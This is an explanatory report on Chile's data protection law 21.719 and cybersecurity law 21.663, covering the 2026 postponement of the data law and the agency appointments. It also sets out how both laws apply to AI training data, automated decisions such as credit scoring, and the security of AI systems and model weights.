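# Chile's data protection law (21.719) and cybersecurity law (21.663) as foundations for governing AI

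## The two laws, their agencies and the delay to the data law

Chile has no law on artificial intelligence, though a bill is pending in the Senate. Two laws from 2024 still apply to many AI systems, because these systems use personal data and run on computer networks vulnerable to attack. Law 21.663, the framework law on cybersecurity, sets security duties for providers of essential services such as electricity, health care and digital infrastructure. It has applied in full since 1 March 2025. Law 21.719 rewrites the country's rules on personal data and creates an agency to enforce them. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but in November 2026 Congress approved a delay until 15 October 2027.

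The cybersecurity regulator is operating, but the data regulator, though created by statute, had no council to run it as of early December 2026. This difference determines much of what Chile can do about AI over the next year.

### The terms of the data law

The official text, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024), defines personal data as any information about a natural person who is identifiable, directly or indirectly. A person may be identifiable by a name, an identity card number, or a set of physical, genetic, economic or social traits that points to them alone. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means someone could reasonably use to identify them at the time of the processing. A dataset that was once anonymous may therefore become personal data when better tools for matching records exist.

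Sensitive data are a narrower class with stricter rules. They include ethnic origin, political and union membership, religious and philosophical beliefs, health, biometric data, sexual orientation and gender identity. The Chilean list also includes socioeconomic situation, which is not among the special categories in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, even if a contractor does the work. A bank that rents a credit-scoring model from a software company is still the controller of its customers' data. The controller needs a legal basis for processing the data. One is consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unequivocal. Others are a contract with the person, a legal duty, and a legitimate interest of the controller that the person's rights do not outweigh. In a dispute, the controller must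 prove that the processing was lawful.

Three further rules fix how far the law reaches:

- Irreversible anonymisation takes data out of the law altogether. Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes while someone keeps the key, does not.
- Data from public sources, such as the press or public registers, stay under the law.
- A foreign company falls under it when it offers goods or services to people in Chile, free or paid, or when it monitors their behaviour, which includes profiling and prediction.

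The data protection law does not cover journalism or purely personal activities. It gives people the right to access, correct, delete, port and block their data and to object to its use. Article 8 bis adds a right concerning automated decisions.

### What came before

Law 19.628 of 1999, which the new data law replaces, gave people some of the same rights but almost no way to enforce them. It created no regulator, so there were no administrative fines. Someone whose data a company had misused had to sue in a civil court, where the judge could add a fine of 1 to 10 UTM, or 10 to 50 UTM in cases about financial debts. The UTM (*unidad tributaria mensual*) is a unit of account that the state adjusts for inflation every month. It was worth 72,440 pesos in mid-November 2026 and 72,802 pesos at the start of December, so the largest fine under the old law comes to about 3.6 million pesos, or roughly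 3,600 US dollars. That is too little to lead many people to sue or many companies to change their databases.

In 2018 a constitutional reform added the protection of personal data to article 19, number 4, of the Constitution, the clause on private life. The reform raised the right to constitutional rank and let people defend it with the constitutional action for protection, but it left the "form and conditions" of processing to ordinary legislation and did not create a regulator. Article 1 of the rewritten data protection law cites that clause as its basis.

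The data law took about seven years to become law. It began in 2017 as a bill from President Michelle Bachelet and a separate motion by five senators. The Chamber of Deputies gave its final approval on 26 August 2024, according to the law firm Carey's *Cámara de Diputados aprueba el texto final del proyecto de ley* (2024), and the gazette published the law on 13 December. It stays close to the OECD's recommendations and the GDPR, according to the Universidad de Chile law faculty's course guide, *Introducción a la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). The cybersecurity law moved much faster. Sebastián Piñera's government drafted it, the Senate received it in March 2022, and it was law by April 2024.

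### Two agencies built differently

The Agencia Nacional de Ciberseguridad (ANCI) has a single national director, so one appointment was enough to put someone in charge. The President appoints the director through the competitive selection system for senior civil servants. The agency writes technical standards and binding instructions, carries out inspections and receives incident reports. It can also impose fines, which are highest for operators of vital importance.

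A council heads the Data Protection Agency, and the President needs the agreement of two thirds of the senators in office to appoint each councillor, which is 34 votes when all 50 seats are full. The original text provided for three councillors, and the 2026 amendment makes it five. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027*, the version that the Senate approved gives councillors a single six-year term and replaces them in batches every two years. To stagger the terms, two of the first five councillors serve six years, two serve four and one serves two. Because a Chilean presidency lasts four years, a president will normally propose names in two rounds, for three or four of the five seats. Under the two-thirds rule, those names also have to be acceptable to part of the opposition. This helps protect a regulator that will have to inspect ministries,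 but it also makes it easy for senators to stop the agency from being set up.

ANCI's *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), a leaflet for the public, lists supervising compliance and imposing sanctions among the data protection agency's powers. The data protection agency will also issue general rules on how to apply the law and keep a public register of sanctions and of certified prevention models, which are compliance programmes that a controller can adopt voluntarily.

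The rewritten law departs most clearly from the 1999 version in its fines, which Article 35 sets at three levels. The conversions use the UTM and the exchange rate of 2 December 2026.

| Breach | Ceiling | Pesos | US dollars | Ceiling for a repeat offender that is a larger company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5,000 UTM | 364 million | 356,000 | Three times the fine |
| Serious | 10,000 UTM | 728 million | 713,000 | Three times the fine or 2% of annual revenue, whichever is higher |
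| Very serious | 20,000 UTM | 1,456 million | 1.43 million | Three times the fine or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is higher |

A repeat offender is a controller that the agency has sanctioned at least twice in the previous thirty months. Small firms that reoffend face the tripled fine but not the fine based on a percentage of revenue. For a very serious breach the tripled ceiling is 60,000 UTM, about 4.3 million dollars, so the 4% rule raises the maximum fine only for companies with annual revenue above roughly 107 million dollars. The basic ceiling of 1.43 million dollars is a modest cost for a large bank, retailer or technology company, so the main deterrent is the percentage. The agency can apply it only after two earlier sanctions have become final, which will take years from the day the agency opens. This is one reason the opening date matters.

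### How the date slipped

Law 21.719 gave everyone nearly two years to prepare, until 1 December 2026. The agency was to be running by 1 June 2026, as Marusic (2026) reported for the newspaper La Tercera in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*. Congress returned to the subject in Law 21.806 of 5 February 2026, a long statute that mostly updates sums of money for the new year. Eyquem (2026), a risk manager at the technology company SONDA, linked that law to the installation of the agency's council in the column *2026 y la protección de datos*.

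An attempt to appoint the council failed. The El Mostrador opinion column *La insoportable levedad de los nombramientos* (2026) blames the wish to impose names without offering the other parties any guarantee of balance, and counts the failure among the causes of the delay. This is one commentator's reading, though it is consistent with the need for a two-thirds vote.

The agency still did not exist at the end of June. By early August, the ministers in charge were considering whether to delay the whole law or change only the parts about the agency, according to La República's *Chile evalúa postergar la entrada en vigencia de la Ley de Protección* (2026). Later that month, the associations of large companies publicly called for a delay, and BioBioChile's *Gobierno estudia aplazar un año la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos* (2026) reported that the government was considering a one-year delay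 because there was no supervisory agency.

A statute set the data law's effective date, so only another statute could change it. A Chilean bill starts as either a message from the President or a motion by members of Congress, and receives a bulletin number whose last two digits show the subject. It goes through one chamber and then the other. In each, a committee and then the full chamber vote on the bill "in general", meaning on whether to legislate on the matter at all. Members and the government can then propose amendments (*indicaciones*), and the chamber votes on the text "in particular", article by article. The government can also send a substitute amendment that replaces the whole text. If the second chamber changes what the first approved, the bill goes back to the first, and a mixed committee settles any remaining disagreements. Finally, the President signs the bill and it is published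 in the Diario Oficial.

The postponement went through all this in eleven weeks. The bill, bulletin 18.623-07, entered Congress on 1 September 2026, according to *Novedades Nueva Ley Protección de Datos Personales* (Flisfisch and Vilches, 2026). It proposed a new date of 1 December 2027 and a council of five. It would also have delayed the matching changes to the transparency law (20.285) and the consumer law (19.496), according to another law firm's alert, Guerrero's *Nueva Ley de Protección de Datos* (2026). On 20 October the Senate's Constitution Committee approved the bill in general with no votes against, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). Later that month the full Senate shortened the extension from December to 15 October 2027 and passed the bill by 33 votes to 6. That was more than enough for an ordinary bill, but one vote fewer than a full Senate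 needs to approve a councillor.

On 17 November, Congress passed the bill that postpones the data law, with the October date and the five councillors in the text (Zecchetto, 2026, *Congreso despacha proyecto que posterga la entrada en vigencia de la ley*). The bill also brings forward the councillors' appointment, and the government expects them to settle the criteria for applying the law before October 2027, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026).

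Congress passed the amending law shortly before 1 December, when the rewritten data protection rules were due to take effect. An amending law takes effect only when the Diario Oficial publishes it, and the Constitution gives the President up to thirty days to object to a bill before signing. If publication had come after 1 December, the rewritten rules would have applied until the amending law was published, imposing duties on every controller with no agency to supervise compliance. This seems not to have happened, because by 2 December President José Antonio Kast had proposed five councillors, a number that makes sense only under the amended text. According to Zecchetto (2026), in *Estos son los cinco consejeros que propuso Kast al Congreso*, they are Sandra Quijada, Carmen Domínguez, Leonardo Soto, Juan Francisco Galli and Roberto Godoy. The Constitution and Economy committees will examine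 them jointly before the Senate votes.

### Was the delay justified?

Business groups argued for the delay on grounds of legal certainty. Many of the law's duties depend on open phrases, such as a "legitimate interest" or a decision that "significantly affects" someone, and the agency that was supposed to explain how it would interpret them did not exist. A company could spend heavily on compliance and then find that the agency disagreed with its interpretation. The government added that companies and public bodies needed more time to adapt, and that the agency needed time to write its rules.

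The weak point in the case for the postponement is that the substantive duties did not change. Their text had been public since December 2024, and it follows the GDPR so closely that years of European decisions could help interpret its open-ended phrases. Some of the Chilean rules were also arriving. Flisfisch and Vilches noted that the Comptroller General had cleared the regulation on prevention models by early September. The missing agency was a good reason to delay fines but a much weaker reason to delay people's rights, which a controller can honour without a supervisor. The August option of changing only the provisions on the agency might have delayed fines without delaying rights, and so might starting on time with warnings instead of fines.

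The 2024 text gave smaller firms written warnings instead of fines during the first year, and the September bill, besides delaying the law, extended this to everyone, according to Carey's *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley que posterga en un año* (2026). If the published law keeps that clause, the first fines cannot come before October 2028. A company would be unwise to rely on the clause without checking the text in the Diario Oficial.

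Other critics accepted the delay but worried about how Chile would use it. El Mostrador's column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if they produce a council, a working agency and timely guidance. Kenneth Daniels, head of the security company Widefense, said in 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) that extra time solves nothing unless organisations review their own defences. Daniels sells such reviews, but his point is sound. Most organisations that were not ready after two years had no deadline from a visible regulator, and they still have none until the Senate votes.

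### What binds until October 2027

Until 15 October 2027, the old wording of Law 19.628 governs personal data, with enforcement through civil lawsuits and fines of at most 50 UTM. It has no general rule on automated decisions, but one provision, which Congress added in 2011, is relevant to scoring models. It allows predictions of commercial risk to be made only from objective information about unpaid debts. The Council for Transparency still monitors how public bodies comply with the law, though it cannot fine them for a breach, and the consumer protection service, SERNAC, keeps its role where a company misuses its customers' data. People can also still enforce the constitutional right of 2018 in the courts of appeal.

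The cybersecurity law applies in full during the delay to the data law. If an attack in the coming months causes an essential service provider's AI system to leak personal data, the provider answers to ANCI for the security of its systems. The people whose data leaked have little recourse beyond the courts and the 1999 law.

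## How the data law applies to AI training and automated decisions

From 15 October 2027, the rewritten data law will apply to AI when developers gather personal data to train models and when organisations use models to make decisions about people. Training falls under the law's general rules on collecting and using data, while a separate article, 8 bis, covers decisions.

### Does the law reach a foreign developer?

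Suppose a company in California trains a chatbot on a web crawl that includes Chilean news sites, blogs, forums and staff directories. These pages contain names, jobs, opinions and photographs of identifiable people. Under article 2, collecting and storing such data already counts as processing, so the company faces questions under the law before any training begins.

The company has no office in Chile, so the law applies to it mainly through article 1 bis, letter c, the rule on foreign companies that offer services to people in Chile. If those people can use the chatbot, the law covers what the company does with their conversations. It is less clear whether the law covers training, because the text published in the Diario Oficial requires the processing operations themselves to be "destined" to the offer, while the GDPR requires only that they be "related to" it. The point of training a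 chatbot is to offer it to people, so the developer has only a weak argument that training falls outside the rule because it trained the model for the whole world, months before it opened the service in Chile. The argument is much stronger for a firm that compiles datasets and sells them only to other developers abroad. If either company hires a contractor based in Chile to do the crawling, the law applies regardless.

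### Is it enough that the pages were public?

The 1999 wording, still in force, gives the developer some support. It waives consent for several kinds of data from public sources, and it exempts all data from public sources from the rule that data may be used only for the purpose they were collected for. The rewritten law has neither exemption. Its Articles 12 and 13 list the legal bases a private company can use, and public availability is not one of them.

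Article 8 c, however, supports the opposite reading. It lets a person object to the processing of data from a public source when no "other" legal basis for it exists. The word "other" suggests that public availability is itself a legal basis, valid until somebody objects. Otherwise the processing would be unlawful from the start, and nobody would need a right to object to it. But article 34 ter makes it a serious breach to process data without consent or another legal ground, and it has no exception for public sources. The better reading is that public availability is not a legal basis, since the opposing argument rests on one word in a clause meant to protect people. The question is still unsettled, though, and a developer's lawyers will raise it.

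Developers who scrape the web for training data can rarely rely on consent, because Article 12 requires it beforehand. Someone who started a recipe blog in 2015, for example, did not agree to the use of their posts to train language models. A platform that trains on its own users' posts is better placed to obtain consent. The law presumes that consent is not freely given when a company obtains it as part of a service that does not need the data, but this presumption does not apply where consent is the only thing the user gives in return. A free social network could therefore try to make agreement to AI training a condition of having an account. Users could still withdraw their consent later, but the withdrawal would not be retroactive.

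The remaining legal basis is legitimate interest, under article 13 d. The processing must be necessary for a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party, and it must not "affect" the person's rights and freedoms. Taken literally, this is stricter than the GDPR, which allows the processing unless the person's interests override the controller's. Almost any large crawl would fail the literal test, because it would affect somebody's privacy. Article 8 a suggests a balancing test instead, because it lets the controller continue after an objection if it proves compelling grounds that prevail over the person's interests. There would be no reason to weigh those grounds if any effect on the person's rights already made the processing unlawful.

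If the Data Protection Agency adopts the balancing reading, European practice becomes a useful guide, though the agency is free to be stricter. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can support AI training, depending on the case. It listed measures that count in a developer's favour, such as leaving out sites with risky data and respecting site owners' signals against crawling.

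A developer that relies on legitimate interest must also publish what the interest is, what kinds of data it uses and whether they come from public sources. If a person objects, the developer must stop using their data unless it can show those compelling grounds. Removing a name's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the name from a stored dataset, and whether the law requires it depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The Chilean test requires anonymisation to be irreversible, while the European board's test requires the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, directly or through queries, to be insignificant. For example, a chatbot that can output a private person's phone number fails both tests.

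The purpose limit in article 3 b lets a controller use data only for the purposes it announced at collection or for compatible ones, with exceptions for related contracts, new consent and statute. A developer that crawls the web sets its own purpose when it collects data, but "training a general-purpose model" may not be specific enough. The limit is a bigger obstacle for a bank that wants to train on ten years of customer-service chats. Its customers wrote in about blocked cards, and training a product to sell to other banks is hardly compatible with that purpose.

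The law also restricts buying personal data. Under article 15, the seller needs the person's consent or another listed ground, such as a legitimate interest, and the contract must state the purposes. If the transfer needed consent and the seller had none, the transfer is void and the buyer must delete everything it received.

### Sensitive data, faces and research

The law is much stricter about sensitive data, which web crawls collect in large amounts. Article 16 requires express consent, except for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, and then only if the processing relates to the purposes for which they published them. The GDPR's equivalent exception does not have this second condition. A patient who describes her cancer treatment on a support forum has made it public so that other patients can read it, which has little to do with training a commercial chatbot. A newspaper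 report about her illness does not meet even the first condition, since she did not publish it. The chatbot's developer cannot rely on legitimate interest either, because article 16 allows it for sensitive data only where non-profit bodies such as parties, churches and unions process data on their own members.

No crawler can filter out every such passage, so on a strict reading, any general web crawl covered by the law breaches article 16. Europe has faced a similar problem for years without finding a fully satisfactory solution. Much will depend on how the agency treats developers who make a real effort to filter but miss some passages, especially because the most serious category of breach covers those who process sensitive data unlawfully and "knowingly".

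Collecting pages that contain records of offences or children's data is also risky. Article 25 forbids the mass processing of data from the state's electronic registers of criminal, civil, administrative and disciplinary offences. Article 16 quáter requires a parent's or guardian's consent to use the data of children under 14, unless a statute authorises the use.

Article 16 ter defines biometric data as data that result from specific technical processing and allow or confirm a person's unique identification, such as features of the face, hand, iris or voice. A photograph of someone on a blog is personal data, but it becomes biometric only when software measures the face to identify the person. A company that does this needs express consent and must tell the person which system it uses, for what purpose, for how long, and how to exercise their rights. The exception for data that people made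 public does not apply. Otherwise, the same exceptions apply as for health data, including medical emergencies, court claims and research in the public interest. Building a commercial face-search engine from Chilean social media photographs would therefore be unlawful without the consent of each person in them.

Article 16 quinquies is the most permissive rule for AI training. It recognises a legitimate interest in processing data exclusively for historical, statistical or scientific purposes, or for studies and research, provided they all serve the public interest. Both private companies and universities can use it. The controller must prove that it took the necessary quality and security measures, and for sensitive data it must also identify and reduce the risks. A controller that meets these conditions may keep the data indefinitely.

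The word "exclusively" rules out a company that trains a model to sell access to it. A university that trains a Spanish-language model and publishes a paper on it seems to be covered, at least until a company licenses the model. The article also requires researchers to anonymise the data they publish. If a model can reproduce passages from its training data, releasing it for download might count as publishing that data. The article does not address this, so a Chilean laboratory that wants to release an open model would do well to ask the agency first.

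### Article 8 bis and its exceptions

Article 8 bis gives people the right to object to, and not to be subject to, decisions based on automated processing of their personal data that have legal effects on them or significantly affect them. This includes profiling, which means using data automatically to evaluate or predict such things as a person's work performance, finances, health or reliability. The right does not apply in three cases:

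- The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract between the person and the controller.
- The person has given prior and express consent.
- A statute provides for the decision and also for safeguards of the person's rights.

Even when an exception applies, the controller must secure the person's rights to information and transparency, to an explanation, to human intervention, to express a point of view and to request a review. The exceptions cover much of what a bank or insurer would want to automate, so people will probably use these safeguards more than any other part of the article.

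The model for article 8 bis was article 22 of the GDPR, and the differences are few but important.

| | GDPR, article 22 | Chile, article 8 bis |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | Decision based on automated processing |
| Effect on the person | Legal, or "similarly" significant | Legal, or significant |
| Explanation | Only in the preamble | In the article itself |
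| Decisions that a statute allows | That statute sets the safeguards | The full list of safeguards applies as well |
| Sensitive data | Special restriction | No special restriction, though article 16 applies |

### A loan refusal with a signature on it

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 412 points, below the cut-off of 500, and an employee who spends a minute on each file signs the refusal. In the EU, the bank would first argue that a person made the decision. European regulators answer that a person's involvement counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

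The bank's argument fails under the Chilean text because article 8 bis omits the word "solely", so the article still covers a refusal that a person signs at the end. *The right to an explanation in automated decision-making* (2026), which compares the two laws, finds significant differences in how much human participation and how serious an effect each rule allows for. Chilean data protection scholars see the omission as deliberate, meant to prevent a token human from being used to avoid the rule. They also read the phrases "to object to" and "not to be subject to" together as a general prohibition, which applies even if the applicant has not objected beforehand. Some Chilean writing on public law still describes the article as if it covered only fully automated decisions.

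Because article 8 bis leaves out "solely", it has no clear outer limit. A loan officer who interviews the applicant, reads the accounts and also looks at a score has used automated processing too. If that were enough, nearly every lending decision would fall under the article. "Based on" should mean more than "informed by", and the agency could reasonably adopt the SCHUFA test of whether the lender draws strongly on the score. SCHUFA has also narrowed the gap between the Chilean law and the GDPR, at least for credit scores, so the missing word may matter less in practice than it did when Congress drafted the bill.

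A refusal that falls under the article can still be lawful. The bank will say that scoring is necessary to enter into a loan contract, which is credible for thousands of small online loans a day but less so for a mortgage that takes weeks anyway. If the exception applies, the bank can keep its model but must give the applicant an explanation, a chance to answer and a review by a person who does more than reread the score. Under article 11, the bank has thirty days to answer the applicant's request and can extend this once by another thirty. After that, the applicant can complain to the agency.

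Borrowers also lose a 2011 rule that requires predictions of commercial risk to be based only on unpaid debts. The rule is in the old article 9, which the rewritten law replaces with a right to data portability. From October 2027, borrowers will have to rely on general principles, such as proportionality, instead of that specific ban.

### What counts as an explanation

Three provisions require controllers to disclose how automated decisions work, at different times. Article 14 ter requires every controller to publish, on its website or an equivalent medium, that it makes automated decisions, with meaningful information on the logic applied and the expected consequences. Article 5 f entitles people who request their data to information on that logic. Article 8 bis also requires an explanation. To add anything to the other two duties, this explanation has to address the particular decision,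 such as why an applicant got 412 points and which facts lowered the score.

In the EU, the same right to an explanation was disputed for years because the GDPR mentions it only in its preamble. The Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, deriving the right from the right of access. It held that the company must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a formula is not enough.

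Chile's law grants a right to an explanation of automated decisions but does not define it. *The right to an explanation in automated decision-making* leaves the right's scope to the future agency and warns of serious technical difficulties with AI systems. If a bank uses a scorecard with twelve weighted factors, it can list the ones that lowered the applicant's score most. For a large neural network, methods that estimate each input's influence can disagree, and the model's own written explanation may not match how it reached its result. The agency could enforce a modest standard that requires an explanation to give the main factors and the changes that would have altered the outcome.

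### Impact assessments

Article 15 ter requires a controller to assess the risks before starting any processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment is always required for mass or large-scale processing, systematic monitoring of a public area, the use of sensitive data without consent, and the systematic and exhaustive evaluation of people based on automated processing.

The first of these applies only where the evaluation has "significant legal effects". Article 8 bis covers decisions with legal effects and those that significantly affect someone in other ways. Nobody has a legal right to a loan or a job interview, so being refused one by an algorithm is serious but arguably has no legal effect. The difference hardly matters for a large bank or a developer that crawls the web, because both process data on a large scale and need the study anyway. But a company of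 forty people that buys a tool to screen job applicants could claim that it never had to study the tool's risks beforehand, even though it would have to give a rejected candidate an explanation and a review. The general duty for high-risk processing is the best answer to that claim, and the agency can strengthen that answer by naming such tools in the list of operations it must publish.

The agency must also set minimum guidance covering at least the description and purpose of the processing, its necessity and proportionality, the risks, and the measures against them. A column in El Mostrador argued in November 2026 that controllers should not wait for the agency before doing the assessment. That is sensible advice, since the law already lists these topics and puts failure to make a required assessment in its most serious category of breach. Chile's rule on consultation is lighter than the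 EU's. When the assessment shows a high risk, a Chilean controller may consult the agency, whereas an EU controller must consult its regulator if it cannot reduce the risk.

### A welfare office

Under article 20, a public office that uses a model to rank families for a subsidy does not need their consent, because it processes the data to carry out its legal functions. It is less clear whether article 8 bis binds the office. Article 21 lists the provisions that apply to public bodies, including articles 4 to 8, most of the 14 series and 15 bis, but it omits 8 bis and 15 ter.

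Article 23, on how people exercise their rights against the state, does not fill the gap. It grants access, rectification and objection, with deletion only in limited cases, and it allows public bodies to refuse requests that would hinder inspections, investigations or sanctions. It does let people object to any processing that breaches the rules for public bodies. It also lets them complain to the agency when a public body denies "any of the rights" that the law recognises, which is the best textual basis for invoking article 8 bis. Two other provisions support doing so. Article 1 subjects all processing to the law, including that of public bodies, and the exception for decisions that a statute allows seems written with the state in mind.

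Some Chilean commentary on AI in government counts article 8 bis among the available protections, while some notes that the law makes exceptions for the administration. *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno* (Guerra, 2026), a report for Congress by its library, includes Law 21.719 among the statutes that govern public bodies' use of AI, but that does not settle which articles apply. The law's list of articles runs from 4 to 8 and omits 8 bis, which is hard to reconcile with applying 8 bis to public bodies. Until the agency or a court rules otherwise, families should not count on article 8 bis against the welfare office, and the office can argue that it need not make an impact assessment. If article 8 bis does not apply, a private lender would owe more to a rejected borrower than the state owes to a family it refuses a subsidy.

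The family would still have some protection. Article 14 ter does bind public bodies, so the office must publish the existence and logic of its automated decisions. The law on administrative procedure (19.880) requires the office to give reasons and allows appeals. Because socioeconomic situation is sensitive data in Chile, a breach involving it would cost the head of the office half a month's salary and could bring a suspension of up to thirty days. Article 24 sets looser rules on sensitive data for police, defence and emergency work.

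The gap matters because the state already automates decisions. *Riesgos de la automatización de decisiones públicas* describes how the tax authorities waive interest and fines. The law gives this power to certain officials, but when a taxpayer uses the automated procedure, no human takes part in the final act. The paper adds that Chilean courts have tended to favor administrative opacity over citizens' rights. In public health, *Transparencia algorítmica y sistema de decisiones automatizadas en salud*, by Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana, examines an automated decision system and finds it to be a pilot of limited usefulness, with significant transparency gaps in both its implementation and evaluation.

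For now, non-binding guidance covers most of these issues. In December 2023 the science ministry sent guidelines to 309 public bodies. The guidelines recommend that these bodies first check whether AI suits the task, and that they keep sensitive personal data out of generative AI tools they have neither contracted nor developed. The judges' ethics code of October 2025 limits AI to a supporting role under the judge's control, but it creates no legal duties.

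The Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information, issued the most detailed text, a set of recommendations, in August 2024. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025), it acted because public institutions had no common way to show which automated systems they were using. Guerra reports that the recommendations cover any system that helps, supports or replaces an official's decision. They therefore also apply when an official signs the final decision. The council recommends that public bodies disclose, without waiting for a request, the systems that affect fundamental rights, such as those that award subsidies, assign school places or support inspections and sanctions. It accepts secrecy where disclosure would cause certain kinds of harm. Public bodies face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations, but they must respond to requests under the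 transparency law, which a family can already use to ask how the welfare office ranked it.

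## How the cybersecurity law applies to AI systems

The cybersecurity law applies to institutions because of the service they provide, whatever technology they use. None of the 55 articles of Ministerio del Interior y Seguridad Pública's *Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad* (2024) mentions artificial intelligence, but the broad definitions in article 2 cover AI systems. A "network and computer system" includes any system that stores, processes or transmits digital data, so the term covers the servers that run a model. An "information asset" is any information stored in such a system that has value to someone. That includes training data, users' stored conversations and a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine its output). A cyberattack is an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal such an asset, or to use it without authorisation.

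Stealing a hospital's diagnostic model is therefore a cyberattack, just as stealing its payroll data would be. Whether anyone must report the theft to ANCI depends on who the victim is.

### Which AI companies provide an essential service?

Article 4 classifies all services provided by the state administration, or by companies under a public concession, as essential. It also classifies these private activities as essential: electricity, fuel, water and sanitation, telecommunications, digital infrastructure, digital services, IT services managed by third parties, transport, banking and payments, social security, post and couriers, institutional health care, and the production or research of medicines. ANCI can add others after a public consultation.

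The cybersecurity law applies to a data centre that hosts AI models for other companies, because the centre is digital infrastructure, but not to a retailer's own server room, which does not provide a service to anyone else.

The law also covers hospitals, and a hospital's duties extend to its diagnostic model because the model is part of the systems it uses to provide care. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers, the hospital must still prevent and report incidents that affect its service. The supplier will usually have duties too, because it manages an IT service for someone else.

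It is unclear whether the law covers a start-up that sells a chatbot to shops. Retail is not on the list of essential services, but "digital services" are, and article 2 does not define them. Read literally, the law covers even a three-person chatbot company, though few people would call its service essential. The EU's equivalent directive, NIS2, avoids this problem by naming the digital providers it covers (marketplaces, search engines and social networks) and leaving out most small firms. The Chilean law has no size threshold. It requires ANCI to set different measures for different organisations, with special regard for small and medium-sized firms, which makes sense only if the law covers some of them. The start-up should assume that the general duties apply unless ANCI, which has the power to interpret the law, confirms otherwise.

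The cybersecurity law is harder to apply to the foreign laboratory whose model the start-up rents. Unlike the data protection law, it has no rule covering companies abroad that serve people in Chile.

### Operators of vital importance

ANCI can designate a provider of essential services as an operator of vital importance if the provider meets two requirements in article 5. The service must depend on networks and computer systems, and an attack on the service or an interruption to it must be capable of significantly affecting public order, the continuity of essential services or what the state must do or guarantee. ANCI can also designate a private company that does not provide essential services if the company has a critical role in supplying the country or is especially exposed to risk.

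In Resolution 187, ANCI (2026) explained how it applies this test. It first checks the two requirements in the abstract, then assesses each institution under five criteria, any one of which is enough: how many people an incident would harm, whether other providers could take over, whether the institution is the only provider, whether other essential services depend on it, and its importance in its sector.

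Several courier companies were on the preliminary list, but ANCI found that they met none of the criteria, partly because competitors could take over their deliveries. The chatbot start-up would probably be excluded for the same reason, since a shop can change supplier or answer its customers itself. A large data centre is more likely to qualify, because ANCI considers how quickly and at what cost an alternative could take over, and a ministry cannot quickly move its systems to another host.

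The first round of designations took over a year. ANCI (2025) published a preliminary list for the first stage in September 2025, covering electricity, telecommunications, the digital sectors, banking, health and public bodies. The second stage ended in July 2026 and added 239 institutions, according to JDF's *ANCI Publishes the Final List of Operators of Vital Importance* (2026). Carey's *ANCI aprueba la nómina definitiva de operadores de importancia vital* (2026) lists their sectors as fuel, water, transport, public concessions, social security and pharmaceuticals, along with some already examined in the first stage. The additions from first-stage sectors include providers of digital infrastructure and technology services, according to Guerrero's *Nuevos operadores de importancia vital* (2026). The total is now 1,154 institutions, according to Roa Núñez's *Servicios esenciales bajo ciberataque*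 (BioBioChile, 2026). ANCI must review the list at least every three years.

Some companies dispute their place on ANCI's list. ANCI received 179 observations on the second preliminary list in a consultation that also took comments on institutions it had left out (ANCI, 2026). *Firmas de grupos Luksic y Angelini van a la justicia* (Vera, 2026) reports that the mining companies Zaldívar, Antucoya and Centinela and the fuel company Copec were among those that went to court in August over their designation, which adds costs and exposes them to fines. The mining cases could test how far the law reaches, because article 4 does not list mining. ANCI can designate a mining company only for a listed activity it also carries out, or through the special route for private companies with a critical role. A broad ruling on that route would matter to AI companies that fit none of the listed activities.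 Copec has less room to argue about scope, since article 4 lists fuel distribution and ANCI notes in its resolution that oil products make up 55% of the country's final energy use.

### Duties and fines

Article 7 requires every covered institution to take permanent measures to prevent, report and resolve incidents, and to apply the standards issued by ANCI and the sector's own regulator. The article leaves most of the detail to those standards. On 19 November, ANCI opened a 30-day consultation on a draft standard that would require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password, and other preventive measures (*Comienza consulta pública sobre MFA*, 2026). The draft covers both essential services and operators of vital importance. It is not aimed at AI, but it would make it harder to use a stolen password, which is one of the simplest ways to reach a model's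 weights or the records it processes.

Article 8 is more specific. An operator of vital importance must:

- run a continuous system for managing security risks and keep a log of what it does;
- have certified plans for cybersecurity and for keeping the service going, and review them at least every two years;
- test its systems continuously and hold drills;
- contain incidents quickly, if necessary by cutting off access to a system;
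- train its staff and appoint a cybersecurity delegate who deals with ANCI.

A designated operator must also obtain the certifications ANCI requires and, when ANCI tells it to, warn people whose information an incident may have seriously compromised. If a designated hospital uses a diagnostic model, its risk system must include the model, and its continuity plan must cover how radiologists will work when the model is down.

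The fines, converted at the rates of 2 December 2026, are as follows.

| Breach | Example | Ceiling | Ceiling for operators of vital importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Ignoring an ANCI instruction when no incident is under way | 5,000 UTM (356,000 dollars) | 10,000 UTM (713,000 dollars) |
| Serious | Failing to report an incident, or to apply ANCI's standards | 10,000 UTM (713,000 dollars) | 20,000 UTM (1.43 million dollars) |
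| Very serious | Withholding information needed to manage a significant incident | 20,000 UTM (1.43 million dollars) | 40,000 UTM (2.85 million dollars) |

A serious breach repeated within a year counts as very serious. Fines are not based on a percentage of revenue, so the ceilings are low for the largest technology companies. In the title of a column in *Ciberataques*, Moore (2026) calls for punishing those who keep quiet about an attack rather than those who were attacked. The law partly follows this approach, because it treats hiding an attack, but not suffering one, as a breach. However, an institution that was attacked can still be fined if it had not applied ANCI's standards.

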